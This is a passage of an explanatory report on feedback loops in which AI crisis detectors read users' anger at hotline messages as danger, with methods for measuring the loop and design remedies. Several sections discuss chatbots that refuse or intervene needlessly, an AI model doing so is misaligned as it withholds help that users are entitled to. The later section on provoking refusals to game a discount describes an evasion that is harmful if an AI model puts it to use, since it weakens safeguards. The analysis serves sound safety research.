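In the first example, the man's memory of that winter scored 74 and his angry reply to the hotline message scored 83. Suppose he would have kept writing about his essay without the hotline message, and his next message would have scored 48. The effect of the hotline message was then 35 points.

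A before-and-after comparison gives only 9 points, the difference between 83 and 74. As on ChangeMyView, the comparison is misleading because his score was about to fall anyway. For someone whose crisis was deepening, the same comparison would count a rise already under way as an effect of the message. The moderators' delays solved this problem on ChangeMyView, but an automated detector acts at once.

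Replaying old conversations through a new detector doesn't provide the missing number either. The man's angry reply is already in the log, so the new detector would score his reaction to a hotline message that it might not have shown him. For people who never received an intervention, the log contains no reaction to score. Some test sets also leave out angry users, which hides the problem further. A replay can still show whether a detector would score an angry reply as danger, which is the fourth link in the loop.

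Logs can be misleading even when they record outcomes correctly. Zezulka and Genin recount a Pittsburgh study in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared less likely to die than those without it, because hospitals had been sending the asthma patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on that low risk and sent them home would have taken away the care that kept it low. Like Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, who write about sentencing, Zezulka and Genin want models to predict the outcome under each possible decision.

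### Silent running

The simplest way to see what people do without an intervention is to run the detector silently, scoring conversations but triggering nothing. This would show how often and how quickly high scores fall on their own. In the small model of the loop, it would reveal a person's ordinary contribution, b, and the detector's persistence, a.

Silent running supplies only a baseline, which can be compared with a later period of intervention only if nothing else relevant changes. If a company runs a detector silently in March and switches it on in April, flags might rise because of a new chatbot model or an upsetting news story. The detector also helps nobody in March, so the best time for silent running is probably before a new detector's launch. If an older detector is still intervening during the test, the data will also include people's reactions to it.

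### Using the threshold that already exists

The Facebook and Wisconsin studies compared people just above a threshold with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A chatbot company could use the same method to look for a sudden jump in later flags at a threshold of 70. The company would still follow its usual rule, so nobody would lose help.

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) illustrates the method with 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Doctors usually ordered a scan with injected dye if the result was above a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so comparing the two whole groups would have been misleading. The age gap was much smaller among patients close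 to the cutoff.

The method assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. If a score of 70 also switches the conversation to a more cautious model, researchers can't tell whether the intervention or the new model upset people. The method also assumes that users can't steer their scores to one side of the threshold. Researchers can partly check both assumptions by looking for jumps where there shouldn't be any, such as in users' ages or at made-up thresholds. The result applies only to people near 70, and someone at 95 might react differently.

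Many people just below the threshold will also cross it a message or two later and get the intervention. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in the share of people who got the intervention, but this makes the estimate less precise. In the study of emergency patients, the estimated effect of crossing the cutoff on a measure of kidney function was −0.1 units, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.1. The estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4, with an interval from −4.9 to 4.0, nearly four times as wide.

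When a conversation has several scores, it matters which one the analysis uses. Some evaluations of hospital alerts have used each patient's highest score, which correctly shows whether the patient ever triggered an alert, but that score may come after the alert and because of it. Suppose the threshold is 70, and two people score 71 and get the hotline message. One calms down, so his highest score is still 71. The other gets angry and reaches 90. An analysis of highest scores places her far from the threshold, so a comparison of people near 70 leaves out those whom the message provoked most.

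*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) calculates how large this error can be. In one example, an alert lowers patients' risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, but the analysis shows a rise of 1 point. Collecting more data makes the wrong estimate more precise, and looking only at people closer to the threshold doesn't correct it.

A standard check is whether the number of people jumps at the score threshold, but this can fail if the alert raises some scores and lowers others. A crisis message could easily do both by angering some people and calming others. Hait recommends also reporting an analysis that uses a score from before any intervention, such as the first score. This only works if the company kept those scores, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that this can require extra data collection.

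Small errors in the score can also help. A slightly different choice of words might have given the man 69 instead of 71 with no change in his state of mind. In *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020) show how to estimate effects by treating such measurement error as a source of random assignment. They have to assume that the error is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. That assumption could fail for a chatbot if, for example, the detector misreads slang and people who use slang also react differently to hotline messages.

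### Adding a lottery

Deliberate randomisation needs fewer assumptions. In a tie-breaker design, the company replaces its single threshold with two, such as 65 and 75. Everyone scoring above 75 gets the intervention, nobody below 65 does, and a coin toss decides for those in between. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) traces the idea to a 1969 proposal to use chance only for people exactly at the cutoff. According to *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018), the score can come from a machine-learning model or from experts' judgement.

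Assigning the intervention by coin toss makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. But someone assigned to the control group at a risk score of 72 may reach 80 two messages later and get the intervention after all. Researchers should still count that person in the control group. Moving everyone who got worse into the intervention group would make the intervention look harmful even if it had no effect. Because some of the control group will have received the intervention, the measured effect will usually be smaller than the real one.

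A company can also randomize repeatedly for the same person. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes this design in a psychotherapy class. After every practice session, the system gave the participant one of four review activities with equal probability, regardless of what they had been given before. A company could similarly show or withhold a chatbot's message at random each time a person is flagged. This produces many more comparisons from the same number of people, and a short-tempered man is compared partly with himself.

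This design is weaker when reactions carry over from one flag to the next. If the message angers the man at the first flag, he may still be angry at the second, when the coin toss withholds the message. In the small model of the loop, a provocation of 0.3 still adds 0.15 to the next score and 0.075 to the one after. The control messages therefore contain some of the anger, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. The design is best at measuring an immediate reaction. To find out whether false alarms sustain themselves, a company should assign people to one rule for a whole conversation or longer.

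A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who temporarily don't get the usual intervention. It lets a company measure the effect of intervening and retrain its detector on people who haven't reacted to an intervention. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) examines how large the group should be. A larger group makes the next risk score more accurate but leaves more people without interventions based on the current score. The paper shows how to find the best size and applies the method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

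Choosing the size of a holdout group is difficult for suicide risk because real cases are rare. In the earlier example, 150 of the 100,000 chatbot users are at risk. Holding out 1% of users would include only about 1.5 of those at risk, which is far too few to learn from. Holding out 10% would include about 15, but none of them would receive the intervention.

### Learning from recorded predictions

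A company that has recorded every score may be able to learn the effect of its predictions without a new trial. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) trains a second model that takes in both the facts about a person and the first model's prediction about them, then uses it to estimate what would have happened under a different prediction.

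A provoked signal usually can't be told from risk that was already there if the same facts always produce the same prediction. Suppose a detector's score equals the amount of anger in a message, and people's later anger always equals their earlier anger. The anger may last by itself, with the score having no effect. Or half of the later anger may come from the earlier anger and half from the system's response to the score. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so collecting more of the same data won't separate them.

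The researchers proved that any of three conditions can solve this:

- **Randomness.** If the detector adds a little chance to its scores, people with identical messages get different ones.
- **Complexity.** The detector's formula may have curves that the real relationship between anger and later anger lacks. If the outcome follows those curves, the score must be having an effect.
- **Categories.** If the prediction is a category, such as "flag" or "no flag", it jumps at points where everything else changes smoothly. This is similar to a regression discontinuity.

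The last two also require that the person's characteristics and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome. The method can go wrong if, for instance, a flag angers only people who were already irritable. In tests on census data with simulated reactions, a small amount of randomness was enough. When none of the conditions held, including the prediction gave worse results than leaving it out.

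Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the facts that go into the model, and that it affects nobody else. The man's angry reply violates the first assumption because it becomes part of the detector's next input. A company could avoid this by using only what he wrote before the first flag as input and treating everything later as the outcome. It would then learn about the first intervention but not about later ones.

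### A worked trial

Suppose a company takes 20,000 borderline conversations, each from a different user, and splits them at random into two equal groups. Only the first group gets the hotline message. The detector later flags 12% of the first group again (1,200 people) and 9% of the second (900 people). The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 3.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Without the message, about 300 fewer people in the first group would have been flagged again, a quarter of the 1,200.

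This is a net figure, so it can hide provocation, as the averages in the moderation studies can. If the message also calmed 200 people whom the detector would otherwise have flagged again, it must have provoked 500. At the extreme, it calmed all 900 people who would have been flagged again and provoked 1,200 others. The trial therefore shows that the message caused at least a quarter of the repeat flags and could have caused all of them.

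The company can learn more by comparing groups of users, provided it sorts them by what they did before the coin toss. It might find that the message raised repeat flags by 8 points among people who had already said they were fine and lowered them by 2 points among everyone else. That would be good evidence of provocation in people like the man with the essay. It would be weak evidence if the company had looked at dozens of groups and reported only the most striking one.

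Departures also complicate this comparison, as they did after Reddit's ban. Suppose 1,500 people leave right after seeing the message, and 500 leave the other group at the same point. Among those who stay, the detector flags 14.1% of the group that saw the message and 9.5% of the other, a difference of 4.6 points instead of 3. But the people who stayed after seeing the message may be more stubborn, or more distressed, than those who stayed without seeing it. A fair comparison includes everyone in the original groups and reports departures separately.

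Even a perfect trial can't show whether the message provoked a particular person. If someone in the first group gets a second flag, the chance that the message caused it is at least 25%, based on these figures. A reviewer who reads that person's conversation still has to judge whether it did.

### Is it acceptable to withhold help?

The serious objection to all of these experiments is that a person in the control group might be in danger. A trial could exclude anyone who mentions a plan or an intention to die, but people often disclose such things indirectly, and a death can't be undone. Liley and colleagues raise the same concern about holdouts in medicine, where patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that when social networks randomise moderation, the content they leave up can hurt other people, and malicious users could exploit the experiment.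 In a private chat, by contrast, most of the danger is to the user.

It is unclear how much help a borderline user loses by not seeing a crisis message. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) tested an automated message with 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. When a participant reported some intent to kill themselves, the tool offered crisis services and tried to answer the person's reasons for not using them. The message appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded 87% of the time, but none of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. An earlier and much larger trial of a similar message had found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. A company that doesn't know whether its own message works is also experimenting on users when it shows the message to everyone,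 but without a control group to measure the effect.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, another sensitive setting. The experiment randomised whether workers had access to an algorithm's risk score, which they could ignore, so it measured the effect of having access. A chatbot trial could similarly leave the chatbot free to mention a helpline in its ordinary replies and randomise only the separate banner.

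Another option is to give all borderline users help and randomise which of two kinds they get. Half might see the standard banner, and the other half a sentence in the chatbot's own reply that offers the helpline number and continues the conversation. If the detector flags 12% of the first group again and 10% of the second, the second response provokes less or calms more. But the trial doesn't compare either response with no response, so if both provoke people equally, it will show no difference.

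A company could also randomise only below its current threshold. With a threshold of 70, it could show the message to a random half of the people who score between 65 and 70, who would normally not see it. Nobody would lose help they would otherwise have received, but the experiment would cause more false alarms and make some of those people angry. The result would also apply only to people slightly below the threshold, though they are probably similar to those slightly above it.

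### Measuring danger without the detector

A trial that counts only later flags can't show whether a flag reflects anger or danger. It needs a second measure that doesn't come from the detector, so that the four cases that look alike in a log produce different results.

| Case | Later flags, compared with the control group | Danger by an independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that was rising anyway | About the same | About the same |
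| Provoked signal without risk | More | About the same |
| Provoked signal of new harm | More | Greater |
| Silence | Fewer | The same or greater |

If the message really helped, there would be fewer flags and less danger.

Trained raters who don't know which group a conversation came from can provide an independent measure. The company can remove the hotline message before they read it, but a reply such as "stop sending me that number" still reveals the group. The company could cut such sentences too, but raters may need them to judge the person's state. Raters also see only what the person wrote, so they can miss someone who has decided to say nothing.

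Asking people directly avoids that problem, but their answers may also be unreliable. Coppersmith and colleagues, who sent participants six short surveys a day for two weeks, warn that people may understate their suicidal thoughts or stop answering if they know a worrying answer will bring a phone call. An earlier study of such calls found mixed evidence that this happens. In the ResourceBot study, any answer above 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 triggered the tool, so a participant who found it irritating could have avoided it by answering 1 or lower. The intervention would then have distorted the survey answers, just as it can distort the detector's scores.

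Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting answers outside the chatbot and never letting them affect its behaviour. But they can't promise to do nothing with the answers. In a panel of 24 experts, about 94% agreed that a research team should contact a participant as soon as possible after a high-risk answer. In a review of 59 studies, only 58% monitored answers and stepped in.

A wellbeing questionnaire some weeks later is further from the moment of anger. If the man was only annoyed, he should be as well as anyone in the control group by then. But many people won't reply, and those who left angrily may be the least likely to. Suicide attempts and deaths would be the most important outcomes, but they are too rare to compare in a trial of 20,000 conversations.

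### What simulated users can show

Researchers can avoid putting anyone at risk by having a language model play the user. They can also run the same simulated person twice from the same point, once with the hotline message and once without, to compare how that person responds in each case. This comparison is impossible with a real person.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran a careful simulation of this kind in *Lost in Delusion*. They wrote 30 fictional personas based on 40 real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions, and ran 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Each persona had two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked a sample of the simulated messages, and their ratings mostly matched the intended level of distress. The chatbots recognised distress about equally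 well in both versions, but some were much less likely to direct the user to help when the distress came with a delusion.

The researchers decided in advance how the simulated user's distress would develop. In one version, the user spends four messages in each of four stages, from casual conversation to thoughts of self-harm, whatever the chatbot replies. This is a good way to test how chatbots respond, but their replies, whether tactless or kind, can't change the simulated user's distress.

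A simulation of the loop would have to let the user react freely, so the reaction would depend on how the language model playing the user portrays annoyance. The simulation will contain too little provocation if the model is unusually polite and too much if it is instructed to be irritable. Researchers could adjust the model until its replies matched those of real people in a trial, but they would need to run the trial first.

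Simulated users are more useful for testing the detector itself. Researchers can write calm, irritated and furious replies to the same mistaken hotline message and record how the score changes. They can then continue each conversation to see whether the alarm fades or sustains itself. This would measure how a detector scores anger after a false alarm without having to guess how many real users get angry.

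## How can detectors and responses be designed to avoid the loop?

Designers can make the loop less likely by choosing responses that anger fewer people, or by changing how the detector scores anger. Researchers have mostly tested whether a response is safe and whether people like it, not whether it stops a risk score from rising afterwards. For most of these remedies, any effect on the loop is therefore inferred.

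### Asking before intervening

A chatbot could ask the man with the essay whether he is describing the past or how he feels now. If he says it was eight years ago, the detector can score his answer as well as his irritation, and the system may not need to intervene. Both the users and the mental health professionals in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. One user's advice was to "ask what somebody means".

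*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample instructions for a chatbot to ask one short question, and only if the answer would change whether it should answer, refuse or redirect. The chatbot should respond straight away to requests that are clearly safe or clearly harmful. These limits matter because each extra question can annoy the user. But as the title indicates, such instructions change how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

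Clarification can also help after a mistaken refusal. In *Useless but Safe?*, 13 of 14 models gave more information when the user gradually explained a harmless purpose over a conversation than when the user stated it at the start. This may be partly because several replies can hold more information than one. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the others, so refusing first did not make them safer in the end.

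Someone in danger can also say they are writing about the past. If the man has already said he is fine, asking him again could provoke him as much as the hotline message did.

### Partial help instead of refusal

OpenAI trained its older models to judge whether a request was harmful, then either comply or refuse. In 2025 it introduced safe-completions, a training method that focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline with a brief reason and alternatives.

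In the last stage of training, the model receives a reward for each response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. With invented values, a detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0, or 0. A flat refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. A safe general answer could score 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can, and a refusal that offers good alternatives scores higher than one that doesn't.

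Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared OpenAI's older o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
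| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This approach could weaken the loop because the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether the person is dangerous, or imply that they are. It also fits the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which vague general answers frustrated people much less than refusals. But the reviewers were judging responses to prompts that other people had written, so the study does not show how the people who wrote them would have reacted. It analysed the harm categories of illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and private information, but not suicide.

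For conversations about suicide, *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with a person. People who mention self-harm are usually expressing distress, not asking for dangerous information. A chatbot can decline to describe a method of suicide and still help the same person edit an essay.

Partial help can also mislead. If an answer is deliberately vague, as in the version that Zheng and colleagues tested, users who find out may feel deceived, as some did when ChatGPT switched models without telling them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more open method, which refuses explicitly but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

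Explaining a refusal may not help when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each judged 18 exchanges with an AI system that refused often, seldom or never. An explanation made people more satisfied with a refusal if refusals were rare, but not if they were common. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, not for safety reasons, so the result may not apply to safety refusals. If it does, explanations will help least when false alarms cause repeated refusals.

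Training can also push models away from partial help. Zheng and colleagues tested several reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that they often ranked partial help below every kind of refusal.

### A staged response to distress

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* proposes the Compassionate Completion Standard, which replaces a sudden refusal with a series of steps. Before the detector flags any risk, the chatbot explains that it has safety rules and will say when one applies. If the detector flags a risk, the chatbot keeps talking, acknowledges the person's feelings, explains the rule in plain language and offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise or help with a message to someone they trust. It also takes responsibility for the restriction: "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." It then helps with the chosen step, checks that the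 plan suits the person and explains how to resume the conversation later.

Several of these steps match what users told Tang and colleagues they wanted, such as an early explanation and a refusal that blames the system's limits instead of the user. But the standard is an untested hypothesis. Yang Ni and Tong Yang, who wrote it, call for randomised trials and warn that the extra steps might prolong a high-risk conversation.

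The standard could also go wrong when the alarm is false. One of its sample lines is that it makes sense to feel overwhelmed "after all you've been through". The man with the essay isn't overwhelmed, so he would still be treated like a patient, though more kindly, and would have to sit through several more steps. Asking a clarifying question at the start would make this less likely.

### Warnings that do not block

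People have less to resist when they can ignore a warning. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude. A small label under the reply shows whether the model found a problem, and users can click for details or carry on. Most of the warnings are about the chatbot's behaviour, such as overconfidence or flattery, so they rarely suggest that the user is a risk.

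The extension checked the conversations of 45 frequent users for one week without showing them its warnings, then made the warnings visible in the second week. Afterwards, 44 said they were more aware of possible harms, and 37 said that a warning they remembered had been at most slightly disruptive. But they challenged or checked the chatbot's claims only slightly more often, after 10.8% of the visible warnings compared with 8.7% of the hidden ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

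The study also gives a rough test of whether warnings lead to more warnings. The same detector flagged 43.2% of replies in the first week and 43.9% in the second, so seeing the warnings had little effect on the overall rate. Serious flags rose from 2.4% to 3.8% of replies, possibly because conversations about physical health roughly doubled, from 21 to 41. The test is weak evidence about anger, because the detector mainly checks for faults in what the chatbot writes and would miss most irritated replies.

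Even warnings that don't provoke people can fail to protect them, because people may ignore the warnings or be falsely reassured by them. Thirteen participants found some warnings excessive, repetitive, badly timed or distracting, and earlier research found that people pay less attention to security warnings the more they see them. One participant said the label "No issues detected" "makes me trust the information more", although it meant only that the detector had found nothing on its list.

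### Predicting how a reply will affect someone

A system could also check a reply before sending it. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) proposes GAUGE, a method that estimates whether a chatbot's reply will push a conversation in a harmful emotional direction. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. GAUGE looks up the probabilities of words on a standard list of emotional terms, including words the model doesn't end up using, and averages them over the reply. It then compares the result with a pattern learned from dialogues labelled harmful or safe. The check adds only 2% to 3% to the running time.

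On a set of labelled dialogues, GAUGE reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier. At that level, given one harmful and one safe dialogue, GAUGE rates the safe one as riskier about a third of the time. In a child-safety test, only 6% of harmful prompts got past GAUGE, compared with 97% for Llama Guard, but this measure ignores safe prompts that are wrongly blocked, so a filter that blocked everything would do better than GAUGE.

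GAUGE may be badly suited to preventing the loop, because it was trained on judgements about whether a dialogue was harmful, not on people's reactions. Its harmful examples include chatbots that ignored a risk, which is nearly the opposite of sending an unnecessary hotline message. Park and colleagues warn that a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score as harmful because of its negative words. A company would probably have to retrain GAUGE on how people responded to past interventions to catch the ones that provoke people.

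Even a good forecast helps only if the system uses it well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The agents could ask a second model to predict the risks of a planned action. On a test of digital office work, they changed 88% to 95% of the actions they had asked about, but the rate of safety improvement was only 0% to 20%. (The two rates have different denominators, so they are only roughly comparable.)

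When the researchers instead blocked every action that the second model rated too risky, all four agents became safer on the office tasks, but three completed less of their work. The feedback did not always help because of its content. When the researchers replaced the real explanations with irrelevant text, one agent scored 3.5 points higher on safety (out of 100) and 10.5 points lower on task completion.

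The result comes from agents doing tasks, not chatbots talking to upset people, but it is still a reason to be careful with the simple remedy of telling the chatbot that the user is probably annoyed by the last message. Doing so may change the chatbot's response without improving it.

### Telling the detector what the system did

A detector can account for an intervention only if its input shows that one happened. A company could log every hotline message, refusal and model switch, with its time, and give the detector this log along with the person's words.

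The simplest way to use the record is to subtract the expected reaction from the score. In the small model of the loop, the angry man's reaction adds 0.3 to his score and keeps it above the threshold of 0.7. If the detector subtracts 0.25 from the score of any message that follows an intervention, his score goes from 0.8 to 0.65 instead of 0.9, and the alarm ends.

The size of the discount is hard to choose. If the average user's reaction adds 0.1 and the detector subtracts 0.1, the angry man's reaction still adds a net 0.2, which is above the 0.15 required to sustain a false alarm. A discount based on the average reaction therefore works for mildly annoyed users but is too small for those the loop traps.

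A large discount also lowers the scores of people who really are struggling. Suppose a person's ordinary messages each add 0.4 and the hotline message doesn't affect what they write. Without a discount, their score stays at 0.8 and they see the hotline message every time. With a discount of 0.25, their score goes from 0.8 to 0.55, 0.675 and then 0.74, and they see it about one time in three. That may be often enough for a helpline number, but it would be a serious problem if the score were also used to decide whether to alert a human.

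A more precise method is to give each signal a separate weight that applies after an intervention. Anger or a repeated request would count for less, because it may be a much weaker sign of risk then than usual. A statement about a plan would keep its full weight, because it is probably rare among safe people with or without the intervention. Estimating these weights would require a randomised trial.

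Because the system intervenes mainly when scores are high, its interventions are more common in dangerous conversations. A detector trained on ordinary logs might therefore treat the record of an intervention as another sign of danger. Randomising some interventions would break the link between interventions and danger. The company should also store its records of interventions separately from the conversation, since Pramod and colleagues found that monitors can treat the text of a refusal as evidence against the user.

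### Separating anger from danger

A detector could score each message separately for hostility towards the system and for danger, with only the danger score triggering a crisis message. The man's complaint about being treated like a patient would raise the hostility score, while a calm message about a plan to die would raise the danger score. The system could respond to high hostility in another way, for example by apologising or offering to stop showing the crisis message.

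Anthropic has drawn a similar distinction in a rule about a different problem, the abuse of its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. The same wording would help in crisis detection, because "sustained" depends on how long the behaviour lasts and "needless" on what caused it. One cross reply to a mistaken hotline message is neither sustained nor needless.

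Applying a rule like this still requires context from the conversation. A classifier needs more than one message to determine whether abuse is sustained, and its input must include the hotline message to determine whether the abuse was needless.

A message such as "You don't care, nobody does" could be a complaint about the chatbot, a sign of despair or both, so it should count towards both scores. Lists of suicide warning signs include rage, so removing all anger from the danger score would lose useful information. It would be safer to discount anger only if it is aimed at the system and comes soon after an intervention.

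### Letting scores fade, and when to switch off

False alarms are harder to sustain when old scores fade faster. In the small model, half of the current score carries over to the next message. If only 20% carried over, a reaction would have to add 0.36 to sustain a false alarm, so the 0.3 added by the angry man's reaction would no longer be enough.

But with faster fading, the struggling person's score would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the system would stop intervening. Designers could lower the threshold to 0.5 to catch that person again, but a reaction of 0.2 would then be enough to sustain a false alarm, and the angry man would be stuck in the loop again. Faster fading alone can't protect him without missing the struggling person.

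Engineers often give an alarm two thresholds to stop it from flickering on and off when a measurement hovers around a single one. A heating system might switch on below 19 degrees and off only above 21. A risk detector could similarly start intervening at 0.7 and continue until the score falls below a lower switch-off threshold, such as 0.55. This makes false alarms last longer:

| The man's reaction | g | Interventions, one threshold at 0.7 | Interventions, switch-off at 0.55 |
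|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Slightly annoyed | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| Annoyed | 0.14 | 3 | After every message |
| Angry | 0.3 | After every message | After every message |

The annoyed man's score falls towards 0.68, which is below the point where the alarm starts but above the point where it stops. With a switch-off threshold, the alarm sustains itself if

g ≥ switch-off threshold × (1−a) − b

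With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.075. That is half the provocation needed with a single threshold.

A lower switch-off threshold also helps the struggling person who finds the message comforting. With a single threshold of 0.7, that person's score keeps crossing it in both directions, so the support switches on and off. With a switch-off threshold of 0.55, the score settles at 0.6 and the support continues. The lower threshold therefore suits quiet support, such as a helpline number in the corner of the screen, better than repeated interruptions.

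A minimum pause, such as the two hours Anthropic leaves between banners, prevents flickering without this drawback, but someone whose crisis begins during the pause won't see a banner.

### Human review, appeals and old flags

A human reviewer can read what came before an angry reply and see that the man was objecting to a mistake, but the number of cases makes this difficult. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. The hypothetical detector from the beginning, with its 1% false alarm rate, would flag about 11 million of them a week. If each review took five minutes, the company would need about 24,000 full-time reviewers.

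Human review is therefore realistic only for rare and serious interventions, such as contacting a relative. Reviewers who have seen a high score may also repeat the detector's mistake, like the interrogators who expected guilt. A company could reduce this problem by hiding the score until the reviewer has formed an opinion, and by clearly marking what the system did just before the user reacted.

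An appeal can be as simple as a button reading "This isn't about me now" next to the hotline message. The man can then correct the system without writing an angry reply, and the company easily gets a label for a possible false alarm. Participants in the Safety Nudges study had a similar button and marked 212 of 647 visible warnings as unhelpful, although the researchers paid them a bonus for giving feedback.

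People in danger may press the button too, so pressing it shouldn't count as proof of safety. One compromise is to let a press stop the banner for the rest of the conversation while the detector keeps checking for new and more specific signs, such as a plan.

Flags that carry over between conversations should expire unless new evidence supports them. Each flag should also record what prompted the behaviour, for example that the user became hostile after being shown a hotline message he had said he didn't need. If the company later decides that the first alarm was false, it should remove any flags that depended on it. Otherwise the user could win his appeal and still start the next conversation under suspicion. However, expiry can also discard evidence of dangers that become visible only over weeks.

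### Missing a real crisis

Some people get angry *because* they are in danger, and a detector that discounts anger after an intervention will miss some of them. The hotline message may have made them worse, in which case their anger is a sign of new harm. If they tell nobody about a plan, anger could be the only sign they give. The risk of missing these people is the strongest reason not to discount anger, and any discount carries some of that risk.

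People who want to misuse a chatbot could also exploit the discount by provoking a refusal on purpose, knowing that the detector will score their next messages as less risky. The automated attackers in the study by Ma and colleagues already did better when they could continue after a refusal.

Designers can limit both dangers by discounting only anger and repetition, and only for a message or two. Statements about a plan, a method or an intention to die should always keep their full weight. The discount should be smaller for detecting misuse than for detecting a crisis, because attackers can study the rule and adapt to it.

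Tests of ChatGPT's alerts for parents suggest that systems may already miss many crises. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with alerts to parents in some high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the institute thought it should have.

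The testers received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. If so, a teenager could describe an immediate danger on a new account without setting off an alert. Expiring old flags sooner could delay alerts further, unless a single serious message could also trigger one.

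OpenAI rejected the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". According to Fried, OpenAI says linking the accounts can take several hours. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

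The accounts with weeks of history had probably also had time to finish linking, so either the history or the completed link could explain why the alerts worked on those accounts. Testers could find out which by linking a new account, confirming that the link is active and only then starting a conversation about suicide.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover the missed referrals, because ChatGPT makes referrals in the chat itself. On that point, the company said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. But ChatGPT could display more hotline resources and still miss a quarter of the cases that need one. It could also be showing many of the extra ones to teenagers who don't need them, so the count alone isn't enough to tell whether either error has become less common.

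### Comparing the two errors

Someone can die if a detector misses a crisis, while an unnecessary hotline message is usually just briefly irritating. This difference justifies many false alarms, but how many depends on whether the message works.

Suppose a missed chance to prevent serious harm is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary message. If the message always prevented the harm, it would be worth showing to anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being in danger. But if it helps only one endangered person in 100, the expected benefit of showing it to someone in danger is only 10 times the harm of an unnecessary message, so the chance of danger must be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the example of 100,000 chatbot users, about 12% of the people flagged were at risk, so the first message would barely be worth showing.

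Repeating the message is harder to justify. A second showing may help only one in 500 endangered people who brushed off the first, so the chance of danger would have to exceed 33% to justify it. If an angry reply is 1.5 times as common among people in danger as among safe people who have seen the same message, it raises the chance of danger from 12% to only about 17%. A stated plan that is 30 times as common among people in danger would raise it to about 80%. On these figures, the system should respond to the plan but should not repeat the message because of the anger.

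The figures are invented, but the argument holds whenever a message works less well the second time. It would fail if people often accepted help at the second or third offer. Researchers could test this by randomising whether the system repeats its offer. Even if they did often accept later offers, a different response might work better than repeating the same banner.

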